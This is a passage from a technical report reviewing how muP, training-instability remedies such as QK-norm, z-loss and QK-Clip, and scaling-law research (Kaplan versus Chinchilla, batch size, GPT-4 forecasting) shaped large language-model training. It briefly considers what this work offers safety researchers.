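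The second step reduces the number of active experts. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and the router sends each token to 8 of them, so each expert processes an eighth of the tokens on average. Sending each token to 4 experts instead halves both the batch size and the total training data per expert. Under the usual square-root rules, the learning rate should be multiplied by about 0.71 for the smaller batch and by about 1.41 for the shorter training. These corrections cancel, so the learning rate can stay the same.

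The cancellation is approximate because each expert now learns from fewer tokens per step, which makes its gradients noisier. Peng and colleagues therefore expected the best settings to drift a little, and they saw only minor drift in experiments with language models and image and video generators. Their method is to tune one dense model and reuse its settings for every mixture-of-experts design.

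They also report that their mixture-of-experts large language models converged 5.3 to 5.5 times faster than dense ones, but most of that gain presumably comes from the architecture rather than hyperparameter transfer. Transfer avoids a new hyperparameter search for each design, which could save a good deal for a developer choosing among dozens of designs. Zhou and colleagues used an earlier set of mixture-of-experts rules, so their comparison doesn't show how Complete-muE would do against a fitted formula.

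### Muon and muP

Muon, a newer optimizer, may make part of muP unnecessary. It adjusts the update to each weight matrix so that the most the update can stretch any input is about the same at every width. This is close to what muP requires of hidden layers, so Chickering expects their learning rate to transfer without a separate rule. Layers with grouped-query attention would still need a correction, for the same reasons as under AdamW. He thinks whether this counts as muP is mostly a question of naming.

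Developers have used Muon in trillion-token runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) covers a 30-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens and a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion. *MuonAll* (2025) describes an earlier model, Moonlight, which has 16 billion parameters and was trained on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight's developers added weight decay to Muon and adjusted the update size for each parameter, which addresses some of the same problems as muP. No published trillion-token run seems to explicitly combine Muon with muP. As developers switch to Muon, it will become harder to tell who has adopted muP, because some will use its central idea without calling it muP.

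### What did adopters save?

MuP could save compute on tuning, produce a better model through better hyperparameters, or prevent a failed run. The evidence for these benefits varies a lot in quality.

The compute used for tuning is the easiest to measure. In the original GPT-3 experiment, tuning took 7% as much compute as the large run, and Blake and colleagues write that a muP search usually takes less compute than one run of the target model. Hundreds of trials at full size would take far more, but no developer would run them anyway. Many teams reuse the settings of an earlier model of similar size, which takes no extra compute, and the original Falcon team needed only short trials during warmup. Compared with these alternatives, a muP search uses more compute, so it has to improve the model enough to justify the difference.

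Fitting a formula does not necessarily take less compute than tuning a muP proxy. If Zhou and colleagues ran every combination of four model sizes and seven learning rates, their search took roughly as much compute as training the 12-billion-parameter model once. Both the formula and the proxy can be reused for other models.

The benefit of better settings is potentially larger, but estimates of it vary widely. In the Cerebras guide, Dey and colleagues describe the GPT-3 result as roughly a twofold compute saving, because the tuned model with 6.7 billion parameters performed comparably to one with 13 billion. Including the compute used for tuning reduces the saving to about 1.8-fold. Comparing losses suggests a smaller gain, since the tuned model's loss was only 2.5% lower than the retrained baseline's. In Kaplan and colleagues' fits, doubling the parameters reduces loss by about 5%, so a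 2.5% reduction is equivalent to having roughly 1.4 times as many parameters. Even that may overstate muP's benefit, because the two models also differed in other ways.

BTLM-3B, another example in the guide, performed about as well as contemporary 7-billion-parameter models with 3.3 times less training compute. Its developers tested changes to the training recipe on a 111-million-parameter model and applied what they learned to the full-size one. MuP may have made those small tests more reliable, but the factor of 3.3 also includes the effect of the changes themselves and any other differences between BTLM-3B and the larger models.

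Gains over a well-chosen modern baseline look much smaller. Blake and colleagues' largest model did only about as well as one with a borrowed learning rate, and Zhou and colleagues found that muP models did slightly worse. The measured benefit therefore ranges from somewhat less than a twofold saving to none, and most of the variation seems to come from how well the baseline was tuned.

There is hardly any evidence that muP prevents failed runs. The guide reports that Cerebras has seldom encountered instability since adopting muP, but calls this anecdotal. There is no matched set of runs without muP, and Cerebras has a commercial interest in appearing easy to train on. In the original GPT-3 experiment, only the muP model had trouble with 16-bit numbers, which counts against the claim. Preventing a single failure in a frontier run could be worth more than all the savings on tuning, but measuring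 this would require many large runs with and without muP.

### Why adoption doesn't show acceleration

Adopting muP can help a team without making its next model arrive sooner, so adoption would show acceleration only if the adopters would otherwise have used noticeably worse settings. The Cerebras guide has some evidence on this. It plots the learning rates of well-known models trained under standard parametrization, including GPT-3, Llama, Gopher and Chinchilla, against their widths. The rates roughly follow the trend that muP predicts, although the developers found them through expensive trial and error. The largest models strayed slightly from the trend, which may mean that their rates were poorly tuned. MuP would have replaced some of the trial and error for teams like these and corrected any remaining mistakes at the largest sizes.

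muP could also help researchers recognize good ideas sooner. New architectures and optimizers often lose to established ones because researchers test them with settings chosen for the old method. "The Practitioner's Guide to the Maximal Update Parameterization" calls this the "parameterization lottery" and argues that muP makes comparisons fairer, since each method's best settings stay stable as models grow. If a laboratory recognizes a good idea a year earlier because of this, the gain could be far greater than what it saves on tuning. The gain would also be nearly impossible to trace to muP, because the new architecture or optimizer would get the credit.

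## Has research on training instability made larger runs possible?

Google trained a model with 540 billion parameters before anyone could properly explain why large runs become unstable. Its engineers dealt with instability by rewinding the run and skipping data, and other teams lowered the learning rate. Later research explained two common failures and reproduced them in small models. This work seems to have helped mostly by letting developers train more aggressively at sizes they could already reach, although at least one team thought its old recipe would have failed at larger scales.

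### What instability costs

*COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes, describes how Google's engineers handled roughly 20 loss spikes while training PaLM 540B. After each spike, they restarted from a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from about 100 steps before it and skipped the data that had triggered it. The repeated steps add up to only about 2,000. Meta planned about 150,000 steps for OPT-175B, a model from the same year, so repeating 2,000 would have added a little over 1% to its run.

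OPT-175B was harder to keep stable. Whenever the loss diverged, Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022, *OPT*) lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. Early in training, they also lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point they replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent, but progress stalled and they switched back. Separately, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts. A lower learning rate can slow all the training that follows, so counting only lost steps can understate how much instability slows a run.

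Large models don't always have this much trouble. *BLOOM* (2022) describes a 176-billion-parameter model that had a single spike and recovered quickly. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the 300-billion-parameter Ling model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores nearly to the level of random guessing. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open model, describes rolling back only for wide spikes.

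At worst, instability prevents a training recipe from being scaled up at all. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem with OLMo-0424, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Spikes became more frequent in larger models, and the gradient slowly grew throughout training. The team concluded that these problems would eventually make training diverge and rule out larger runs.

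### Attention logits that grow

The scores that attention computes from queries and keys are called logits:

attention logit = (query · key) / √d

where d is the number of entries in each query and key. A function called softmax then turns the logits into weights that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total. Logits of 1 and 2 give weights of 27% and 73%. If both logits become ten times larger, the weights are 0.005% and 99.995%, so practically all the attention goes to one token.

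This is called saturation, and it makes learning difficult. A weight p responds to a small change in its own logit at a rate of p × (1 − p), which is 0.20 in the first case and 0.00005 in the second. The gradient through the softmax shrinks accordingly, so training can hardly correct the layer.

Logits can grow quickly because they depend on both the query weights and the key weights, so doubling both makes the logits four times larger. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that the growth came from queries and keys getting larger rather than pointing in more similar directions. They also saw the instability in a version of attention without softmax, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

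Query-key normalization (QK-norm) prevents the growth by rescaling each query and key before comparing them. A common version divides by the root mean square:

normalized query = query / √((q₁² + q₂² + … + q_d²) / d)

and does the same to the key. Both then have length √d, so the logit can't exceed √d, or about 11 when d is 128. Trained scaling factors can raise this limit somewhat. Dehghani and colleagues proposed QK-norm for a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters after its attention logits grew too large.

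### Output logits that drift

The last layer of a language model gives every possible next token a logit. The loss is

loss = log Z − logit of the correct token

where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Adding 100 to every logit raises both terms by 100 and leaves the loss unchanged. Training therefore has no direct reason to keep the logits near any particular level.

Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) explain why logits drift in *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*. If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the first is correct, the gradients of the loss with respect to the three logits are −0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to zero. Plain gradient descent preserves this balance, so the average of the output weights doesn't change. But Adam divides each gradient by its usual size, which differs greatly between common and rare tokens. If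 Adam rescaled these three gradients to −1, 1 and 1, they would no longer cancel, and repeated updates would push the average logit down.

The drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, but language models usually train partly in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format whose values get further apart as they get larger. Neighboring values are about 0.008 apart near 1 but 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. Logits of 1,000 and 1,002 give probabilities that differ by a factor of about seven, but bfloat16 rounds 1,002 to 1,000 or 1,004.

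Chen and colleagues varied the numerical precision of the output layer in 28-million-parameter models trained on about 28 times the compute-optimal amount of data. Training diverged earliest with only 16-bit numbers, later with a mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers, and remained stable with 32-bit numbers, even though the logits still grew. The team calls these failures "time bombs" because a run can look stable until it has used most of its compute. The team provoked the failures with high learning rates and no weight decay, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary runs would fail this way.

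The usual remedy is z-loss, which PaLM's developers introduced. It adds a penalty to the loss:

total loss = loss + 0.0001 × (log Z)²

If log Z drifts from 0 to −100, the penalty rises from 0 to 1, which is large for a language model whose loss is around 2. Chen and colleagues instead propose using stochastic gradient descent with momentum for the output layer and AdamW for everything else. In their tests, this kept the logits nearly flat and prevented the time bombs.

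### Reproducing the failures in small models

Few researchers can afford to make a 100-billion-parameter model fail on purpose, but Wortsman and colleagues at Google DeepMind showed that they may be able to study the same failures in small models. Without QK-norm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. A rate that is safe for a small model can therefore be too high for a large one, and raising the small model's rate can cause the same failure. With high enough rates, the team reproduced the growth of attention logits in small transformers and the drift of output logits in a model with 2.4 million parameters.

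To compare remedies, they trained each model at seven learning rates from 0.0003 to 0.3 and measured its learning-rate sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of [min(final loss, initial loss) − best loss]

The average is over the learning rates, and the best loss is the lowest loss reached at any of them. Capping the final loss at its initial value keeps one failed run from dominating the result. A model that guesses at random among the 32,101 tokens in the vocabulary starts with a loss of about 10.4. For example, if the runs at five learning rates reached a loss of 3.0 and the runs at two others failed completely, the sensitivity would be 2 × 7.4 / 7, or about 2.1, whereas it would be zero if all seven runs reached 3.0.

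QK-norm greatly reduced sensitivity to the learning rate. With it, a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained successfully at a learning rate of 0.3, which is 2,500 times the peak planned for OPT-175B. Z-loss fixed the drift in output logits, which appeared at every model size when there was no weight decay. Longer warmup and independent weight decay also reduced sensitivity. MuP kept the best learning rate stable across model sizes, but it didn't reduce sensitivity or remove the need for QK-norm at high learning rates. Even with QK-norm, sensitivity rose with model size, and adding layers raised it faster than adding width.

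The team then tried to predict a divergence. For each learning rate, they fitted a curve relating model size to the largest attention logit in the first block after 2,000 training steps. Every model whose largest logit had exceeded 10,000 had diverged. For a learning rate of 0.01, the curve crossed that value at the next size up, 4.8 billion parameters. They trained that model without QK-norm and it diverged, with a largest logit close to the forecast.

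Similar trends in the gradients revealed a problem that few people had documented. The Adam optimizer divides each update by the typical gradient size plus a small constant ε, which prevents division by zero. Gradients shrank as models grew, until they were about the size of the default ε of 10⁻⁸. When the typical gradient size equals ε, updates are half as large as intended. Lowering ε to 10⁻¹⁵ improved the loss of a 4.8-billion-parameter model at a learning rate of 0.3, while raising it to 10⁻⁶ made training diverge.

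These experiments covered slow divergence but not sudden spikes. Each standard run used only about 13 billion tokens, whereas developers now train on trillions. The experiments could easily have missed a failure that builds up over a long run, like Chen and colleagues' time bombs.

### The edge of stability

A separate line of theory deals with sudden instability. On a bowl-shaped loss with a single weight w and curvature λ, one step of gradient descent gives

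new w = (1 − learning rate × λ) × w

With a learning rate of 0.01 and a curvature of 150, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w switches sign and halves in size. With a curvature of 210, the factor is −1.1, so w still switches sign but grows by 10% each step. The swings grow whenever the curvature exceeds 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 200 here.

Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) that sharpness in real networks climbs to this boundary and stays near it. When they lowered the learning rate partway through training, which raises the boundary, sharpness climbed to the new boundary. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes the loss near the boundary as going up and down over short periods but falling over longer ones.

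A loss spike could be a network crossing the boundary and bouncing into a flatter region. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) illustrates this with a two-weight model trained at a learning rate of 0.95. From a steep starting point, the loss rises tenfold within two steps. The model then settles where the curvature is 2.01, just below the boundary of 2.11.

With Adam, the boundary applies to the curvature after Adam has rescaled each weight's update, and it is about 38 divided by the learning rate at the usual momentum setting. Adam rescales updates using a running average of gradient sizes, and a setting called β₂ controls how slowly that average changes. Wortsman and colleagues summarize later work by Cohen's group, which found that a slow-changing average produced spikes, while a faster-changing one let Adam shrink its updates in time. *COPUS* gives a similar explanation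 for spikes that follow an increase in batch size. The developers raise the learning rate at the same time, but Adam's updates still depend on the old gradient sizes, so they are too large for a few steps.

The theory doesn't seem to have produced a remedy that developers now use, though it helps explain two that they already had. Researchers had reported as early as 2018 that faster forgetting prevents spikes. Warmup was also common before Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2021 that it works by moving the network into flatter regions. The theory may be indirectly linked to QK-norm, which Wortsman and colleagues say was based on unpublished work on transformer instability by Gilmer and others. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns that sharpness measured on the whole dataset can be misleading in ordinary training, where each step uses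 only a small batch. It is still unknown whether the spikes in large language-model runs are crossings of the boundary.

### OLMo 2

Walsh and colleagues changed the OLMo recipe to fix its instability and published tests of several of the changes. They measured a spike score, the percentage of values at least seven standard deviations from the average of the previous 1,000. They shortened warmup to make spikes appear quickly. Starting all weights at the same scale, instead of giving later layers smaller initial weights, reduced the gradient's spike score from 0.40 to 0.03. In another test, QK-norm combined with normalizing each block's outputs instead of its inputs reduced the score from 0.108 to 0.069, though neither change worked well alone.

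The team also found that batches that caused spikes often contained long repeated sequences, so it removed documents in which a short run of tokens occurred 32 or more times in a row. This prevented many gradient spikes but did not affect the gradient's slow growth. The team added z-loss, citing PaLM and Wortsman and colleagues, and lowered ε from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸.

The largest OLMo 2 model has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 6.6 trillion tokens. Its peak learning rate was 0.0006, six times the 0.0001 used for the 30-billion-parameter version of OPT. OLMo 2 also used larger batches and differed in many other ways, so the increase can't be attributed entirely to the stability remedies. Developers could already train models of this size in 2022, which suggests that the remedies did more to allow higher learning rates than to allow larger models.

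The teams don't agree on every detail. Walsh and colleagues found that it made no difference whether normalization layers had trainable scaling factors, but Chen and colleagues, who used smaller models at high learning rates, found that these factors greatly reduced fast spikes in all five pairs of matched runs.

### Kimi K2 and QK-Clip

*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active. The team wanted to use Muon because models trained with it learn more from each token than those trained with AdamW. But when they tested Muon on a 53-billion-parameter model, the attention logits quickly passed 1,000. They couldn't use QK-norm because Kimi K2's form of attention saves memory by never fully computing the keys during inference.

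The team's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. After each training step, it compares the largest logit in each attention head with a threshold of 100 and calculates

γ = min(1, 100 / largest logit)

It then multiplies both the head's query weights and its key weights by √γ. If the largest logit is 400, γ is 0.25, so this step halves both sets of weights and brings the logit back to 100. Weights that encode word position need a slightly different rule because heads share some of them.

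Kimi K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike. Its largest logits soon reached the QK-Clip threshold, stayed there for about the first 30% of training and then fell without further intervention. The team didn't train a trillion-parameter model without QK-Clip for comparison, so nobody knows how badly that run would have gone. They also report that logits exploded less often with AdamW than with Muon. QK-Clip may therefore have been necessary to use Muon at this scale, but not to train a model this large with another optimizer.

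Other developers soon adopted QK-Clip. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes built-in support for Muon with QK-Clip in Nvidia's training software. *Motif 3* (2026) reports that when several query heads shared one key, repeated clipping shrank the shared key weights towards zero faster than training could restore them. The team therefore split the reduction unevenly between queries and keys. *Musec* (2026) found that QK-Clip made Muon more stable in small models trained at high learning rates, but noticeable oscillations remained.

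There is no single logit value at which training becomes dangerous. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) measured attention logits of about 4,800 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a widely used model. A threshold of 100 would have shrunk the logits in about 27 of its heads, where they are apparently large by design.

Loss spikes also still occur. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the successor to K2-V2 and unrelated to Kimi K2, describes rollbacks and restarts in the training of a 375-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter version, only 52% of spikes came in the first 40% of training. Gradient size was a poor predictor of them, although Walsh and colleagues had often seen gradient spikes before loss spikes in OLMo-0424.

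### Did the remedies come from science or engineering?

The remedies developers rely on most came from work on large models. PaLM's engineers introduced z-loss, and QK-norm came from work on a 22-billion-parameter vision model. Moonshot AI developed QK-Clip to control the growth in attention logits it saw when training with Muon, including in a trial of a 53-billion-parameter model. OLMo 2's developers created their data filter after inspecting the batches where training runs had spiked.

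Small-scale research mainly explained these remedies and showed when they would be needed. It also corrected some engineering habits, such as skipping the batch that triggered a spike. Chen and colleagues found that this only postponed the next spike, even when they also restored the optimizer's earlier state, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the model's weights or the optimizer and not just in the data. The case for a much smaller ε and the proposal to change the output layer's optimizer came directly from small-scale research, but the evidence for both comes from models with fewer than 5 billion parameters.

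Without this small-scale research, developers would probably still have had z-loss, QK-norm and QK-Clip. But they might have applied them later or less widely, and spent more compute finding out which ones they needed. The published runs don't show how much more compute.

### What safety researchers could gain

The safety case rests on how little compute these experiments need. Training a 10-million-parameter model in Wortsman and colleagues' setup takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations, while OPT-175B's planned run comes to about 3 × 10²³. A university group can therefore study a failure that once appeared only in the largest laboratories. The prediction at 4.8 billion parameters is also a useful example for safety work. Wortsman and colleagues found an internal quantity that changes smoothly with model size, identified a level associated with failure, and tested their forecast on a larger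 model. Safety researchers would like to predict deception or dangerous skills in the same way.

A diverging loss is much easier to predict than deception. Divergence is obvious when it happens, researchers already knew which quantity to measure, and they can cause the failure in a small model by raising a single setting. A small model may have no counterpart to a large model's deceptive behavior, however it is trained. Wortsman and colleagues say their work helps large runs and lets researchers study stability without large resources.

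Developers can immediately use research on training instability to avoid failed runs and train at higher learning rates, and for now they gain more from it than safety researchers do. Publishing another stability fix probably speeds up the largest laboratories only a little, since they see these failures in their own runs and have strong reasons to fix them. Smaller developers, who can't afford many failed runs, may benefit more.

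## How did scaling-law research change the use of compute?

A developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Before 2020, researchers typically trained a model until its loss had almost stopped falling. Scaling laws let them calculate the best balance between model size and amount of text in advance. But the two most influential studies disagreed about that balance, and developers of the largest models followed the less accurate one for about two years.

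### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses with

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word comes next. The second term is the extra loss caused by the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss caused by limited training.

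Training compute C is about 6ND, so a fixed budget means that D = C / 6N, and doubling the model halves the data. Substituting this into the formula gives

loss = E + A / N^α + B × (6N / C)^β

As N grows, the second term falls and the third rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, so setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

α × A / N^α = β × B / D^β

If α and β are nearly equal, the best split is therefore the one at which limited size and limited data add about the same amount of loss. Solving for N and D gives

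N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (C/6)^(α/(α+β)) / G

with G = (αA / βB)^(1/(α+β)). When α = β, both N and D grow as the square root of compute, so four times the compute should buy a model twice as large and twice as much data.

The constants come from experiments. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt by Besiroglu and colleagues, re-estimated them to correct errors in the original fit. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give the new values as E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, the best ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that this ratio stays nearly constant as compute grows only because α and β are so close.

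### Bigger models or more data?

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that "big models may be more important than big data" and recommended using most extra compute to train larger models. In their fits, the best model size grew as C^0.73 and the data as C^0.27, where C is compute, so ten times the compute meant 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. They found that larger models learn more from each token, so stopping a large model early takes less compute than training a small one to the end. They estimated that stopping at 10% above the final loss, instead of 2%, reached a given loss with 65% less compute and a model 2.7 times larger.

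Other developers acted on this scaling law. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) says it influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. By early 2022 the largest dense model had 530 billion parameters, three times as many as GPT-3, but developers still trained most large models on roughly 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best split of compute between model size and data in three ways. They recorded the lowest loss any model reached at each level of compute, trained models of many sizes on each of nine fixed budgets, and fitted the formula above. The resulting exponents for model size were 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

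To test whether a smaller model trained on more data would make better use of the same compute, DeepMind trained Chinchilla with the compute budget of Gopher, its earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It scored 67.6% on MMLU, against Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. Because it had a quarter of the parameters, it also needed much less compute to run. The comparison doesn't entirely isolate the effect of model size and data, because Chinchilla also used AdamW instead of Adam and kept a more precise copy of its weights, and in a smaller model these changes lowered the loss on their own.

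In 2021, 73 forecasters predicted, on average, that the best MMLU score in June 2023 would be 63.4%. Chinchilla passed that score more than a year early. But Gopher had already passed their prediction for June 2022, so the forecasters were underestimating progress even before Chinchilla.

### One budget, both ways

For a training budget of 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues calculated that the 2020 scaling law gives a model size of 4.68 billion parameters and their own law gives 2.86 billion. Dividing the budget by six times the parameter count gives 36 billion training tokens for the larger model and 58 billion for the smaller. They trained models close to both sizes, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

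The gap between the model sizes recommended under the 2020 and 2022 scaling laws widens as compute grows. Gopher's training budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs is 576 times a budget of 10²¹ FLOPs. For that increase, the recommended model size is multiplied by 576^0.73, or about 104, under the 2020 law and by 576^0.5, or 24, under the 2022 law.

| Budget | Kaplan and colleagues | Hoffmann and colleagues |
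|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ operations | 4.7 billion parameters, 36 billion tokens | 2.9 billion parameters, 58 billion tokens |
| 5.76 × 10²³ operations | 485 billion parameters, 198 billion tokens | 69 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |

With the corrected constants, the loss at the larger budget comes to

485 billion parameters: 1.82 + 0.04 + 0.15 = 2.01

69 billion parameters: 1.82 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 1.97 (after rounding)

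Nearly four-fifths of the larger model's avoidable loss comes from having too little data. Although the difference in loss is only 0.04, a balanced split could reach a loss of 2.01 with about 30% of the compute. Gopher's actual split was closer to balanced, and by the same calculation a balanced one would have matched its loss with about half the compute.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning-rate schedule. The earlier study had used one long schedule for every run, so runs that stopped early never reached the stage where a falling learning rate lowers the loss. Porian and colleagues tested this explanation and others in more than 900 training runs on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They began with a close copy of the 2020 setup and corrected one thing at a time.

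| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the last layer's compute | 0.71 |
| Also scale warmup with model size | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and optimizer for each model, without decay | 0.50 |

Leaving out the last layer understated compute by about 10% for the larger models and about 90% for the smallest. Warmup was fixed at 1.57 billion tokens, which was longer than the optimal length of an entire run for small models. Small models therefore had to train past their optimal length to finish warmup, which made data needs seem to grow slowly with compute. Matching the learning-rate decay schedule to the length of each run made little difference, and the final setup reached a scaling exponent of 0.50 without any decay.

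Pearce and Song place more emphasis on how the 2020 study counted parameters. It left out the embeddings, which are a negligible share of a model with many billions of parameters but about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate training at the small sizes of the 2020 study, left out the embeddings, and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. In five tiny models they trained, the exponent was 0.49 with embeddings and 0.74 without. The two explanations overlap, since both involve weights and compute that grow with the vocabulary. They differ mainly on how much poor tuning contributed.

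Researchers still argue about the exact exponent. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) identifies biases in the fixed-budget method, and its fits to 217 of the original runs give exponents of 0.56 to 0.57. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) examines how different constants can fit the same runs about equally well. *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 and 2022 formulas into one that extrapolates better in most of its tests.

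These refinements probably matter much less than the original correction. Extrapolating from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations with an exponent of 0.57 instead of 0.50 makes the recommended model 1.9 times larger. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Choosing the wrong size wastes a lot of compute only when the model is several times too large, as the largest models of 2021 were, or several times too small.

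### Why developers now train past the best split

The Chinchilla split minimizes the loss for a given amount of training compute, but it ignores the compute needed to run the model afterwards. Kaplan and colleagues had already noted in 2020 that accounting for this favors smaller models. At Gopher's budget, the formula with corrected constants gives a best model of 72 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens. A model half that size can reach the same loss with 3.4 trillion tokens, which takes about a quarter more training compute. The smaller model uses half as much compute per token when it runs, so the savings offset the extra training compute once users have processed about 2 trillion tokens.

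Training a smaller model on more data has a limit. A model a quarter of the size would need about 24 trillion tokens and 4.5 times the training compute to reach the same loss.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still gives 20 training tokens per parameter as the rule of thumb, and describes models far above that ratio as deliberately overtrained to make them cheap to run. Recent open models have about ten times that ratio, with 214 tokens per parameter for the larger Apertus model and 206 for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. For mixture-of-experts models, the ratio depends on whether one counts all parameters or only the active ones. Kimi K2 has 484 tokens per active parameter but only about 15 per parameter overall.

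### Batch size and parallel training

Scaling-law research also helped developers use more chips at once. In data parallelism, each chip calculates the gradient for its share of a batch, and the system averages the results before updating the weights. Training steps must happen one after another, so extra chips shorten a run only if larger batches reduce the number of steps.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out when they do. A batch gives a noisy estimate of the gradient over all the data, and the noise shrinks as the batch grows. They compare noise and signal with the gradient noise scale, which in its simplest form is

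noise scale = total variance of the gradient between examples / squared length of the average gradient

If the developer chooses the best learning rate for each batch size,

progress per step = maximum progress / (1 + noise scale / batch size)

If the noise scale is 1 million tokens, a batch of 100,000 tokens achieves 9% of the maximum progress per step and a batch of 200,000 achieves 17%, so doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps. Doubling the batch from 10 million to 20 million tokens raises progress only from 91% to 95%, while using twice the compute per step.

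The turning point is the critical batch size, which is the minimum amount of data needed to reach a given loss divided by the minimum number of steps. Training at this batch size takes twice the minimum data and twice the minimum steps. For example, if a run needs at least 10,000 steps and at least 10 billion tokens, the critical batch size is 1 million tokens, and training with it takes 20,000 steps and 20 billion tokens. With batches of 4 million tokens, the run takes 12,500 steps and 50 billion tokens. Compared with training at the critical batch size, the developer uses four times as many chips and 2.5 times as much compute to finish 1.6 times as fast.

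Across eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten. That batch ranged from tens of thousands of examples for image recognition to millions for an agent playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale rises as the loss falls, so developers can use larger batches later in training. Kaplan and colleagues found that the critical batch size for language models doubles with every 13% drop in loss. DeepMind doubled the batch size partway through training both Gopher and Chinchilla.

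This work mostly saves time rather than compute, but saving time can still make a model available sooner. It made the 2020 recommendations especially convenient for a company with many chips. Under those fits, ten times the compute meant a larger model and a batch 1.7 times larger, with only 7% more steps. If model size and training tokens are scaled equally, the same increase in compute requires 3.2 times as many tokens, so a developer must use much larger batches or accept a longer run.

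### Forecasting GPT-4

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss with a formula that uses only compute:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative, and c is a floor like E in the Chinchilla formula. The team fitted the formula to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the smallest used about a ten-billionth. The team made its forecast shortly after the run began, without using any of the run's early results. The forecast was very close when tested on internal code that was not in the training data.

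The team also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming exercises. They left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, though GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

OpenAI argues that such forecasts can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, and hopes that developers will routinely register them before large training runs. But the HumanEval method covers only problems that every small model in the fit can solve at least once in many attempts, so it can't forecast skills that small models lack entirely, the kind that most worry safety researchers. OpenAI also reports that larger models had done worse on a task called Hindsight Neglect until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

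Forecasting loss is therefore useful mainly for planning, investment, and checking whether a run is on track. It helps safety only if loss can be linked to particular dangerous abilities, and a single programming test is a small step towards that.

### Safety researchers and the race to scale

Ten researchers at OpenAI wrote the 2020 scaling-law paper. Four of them (Kaplan, McCandlish, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei) later helped found Anthropic, an AI company that says safety is central to its purpose.

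According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, some of the company's founders noticed in the mid-2010s that larger AI systems were consistently smarter, and suspected that total training compute was the most important ingredient. In 2019 they made this idea precise with scaling laws. Anthropic presents rapid progress as a predictable consequence of growing compute, and expecting such progress is a reason it is concerned about safety. *Jared Kaplan Statement*, a submission to a US Senate forum, gives the same history under the heading of AI safety risks. On this view, scaling laws give people early warning of powerful AI, so they can start preparing for it.

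Anthropic writes that the scaling-law results partly justified the team's next major effort, GPT-3. This account dates from after Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, so it is weaker evidence of what motivated the research at the time. The 2020 paper mostly discusses how to train better models efficiently, although Kaplan and colleagues warn that a smooth fall in loss could hide abrupt changes in ability.

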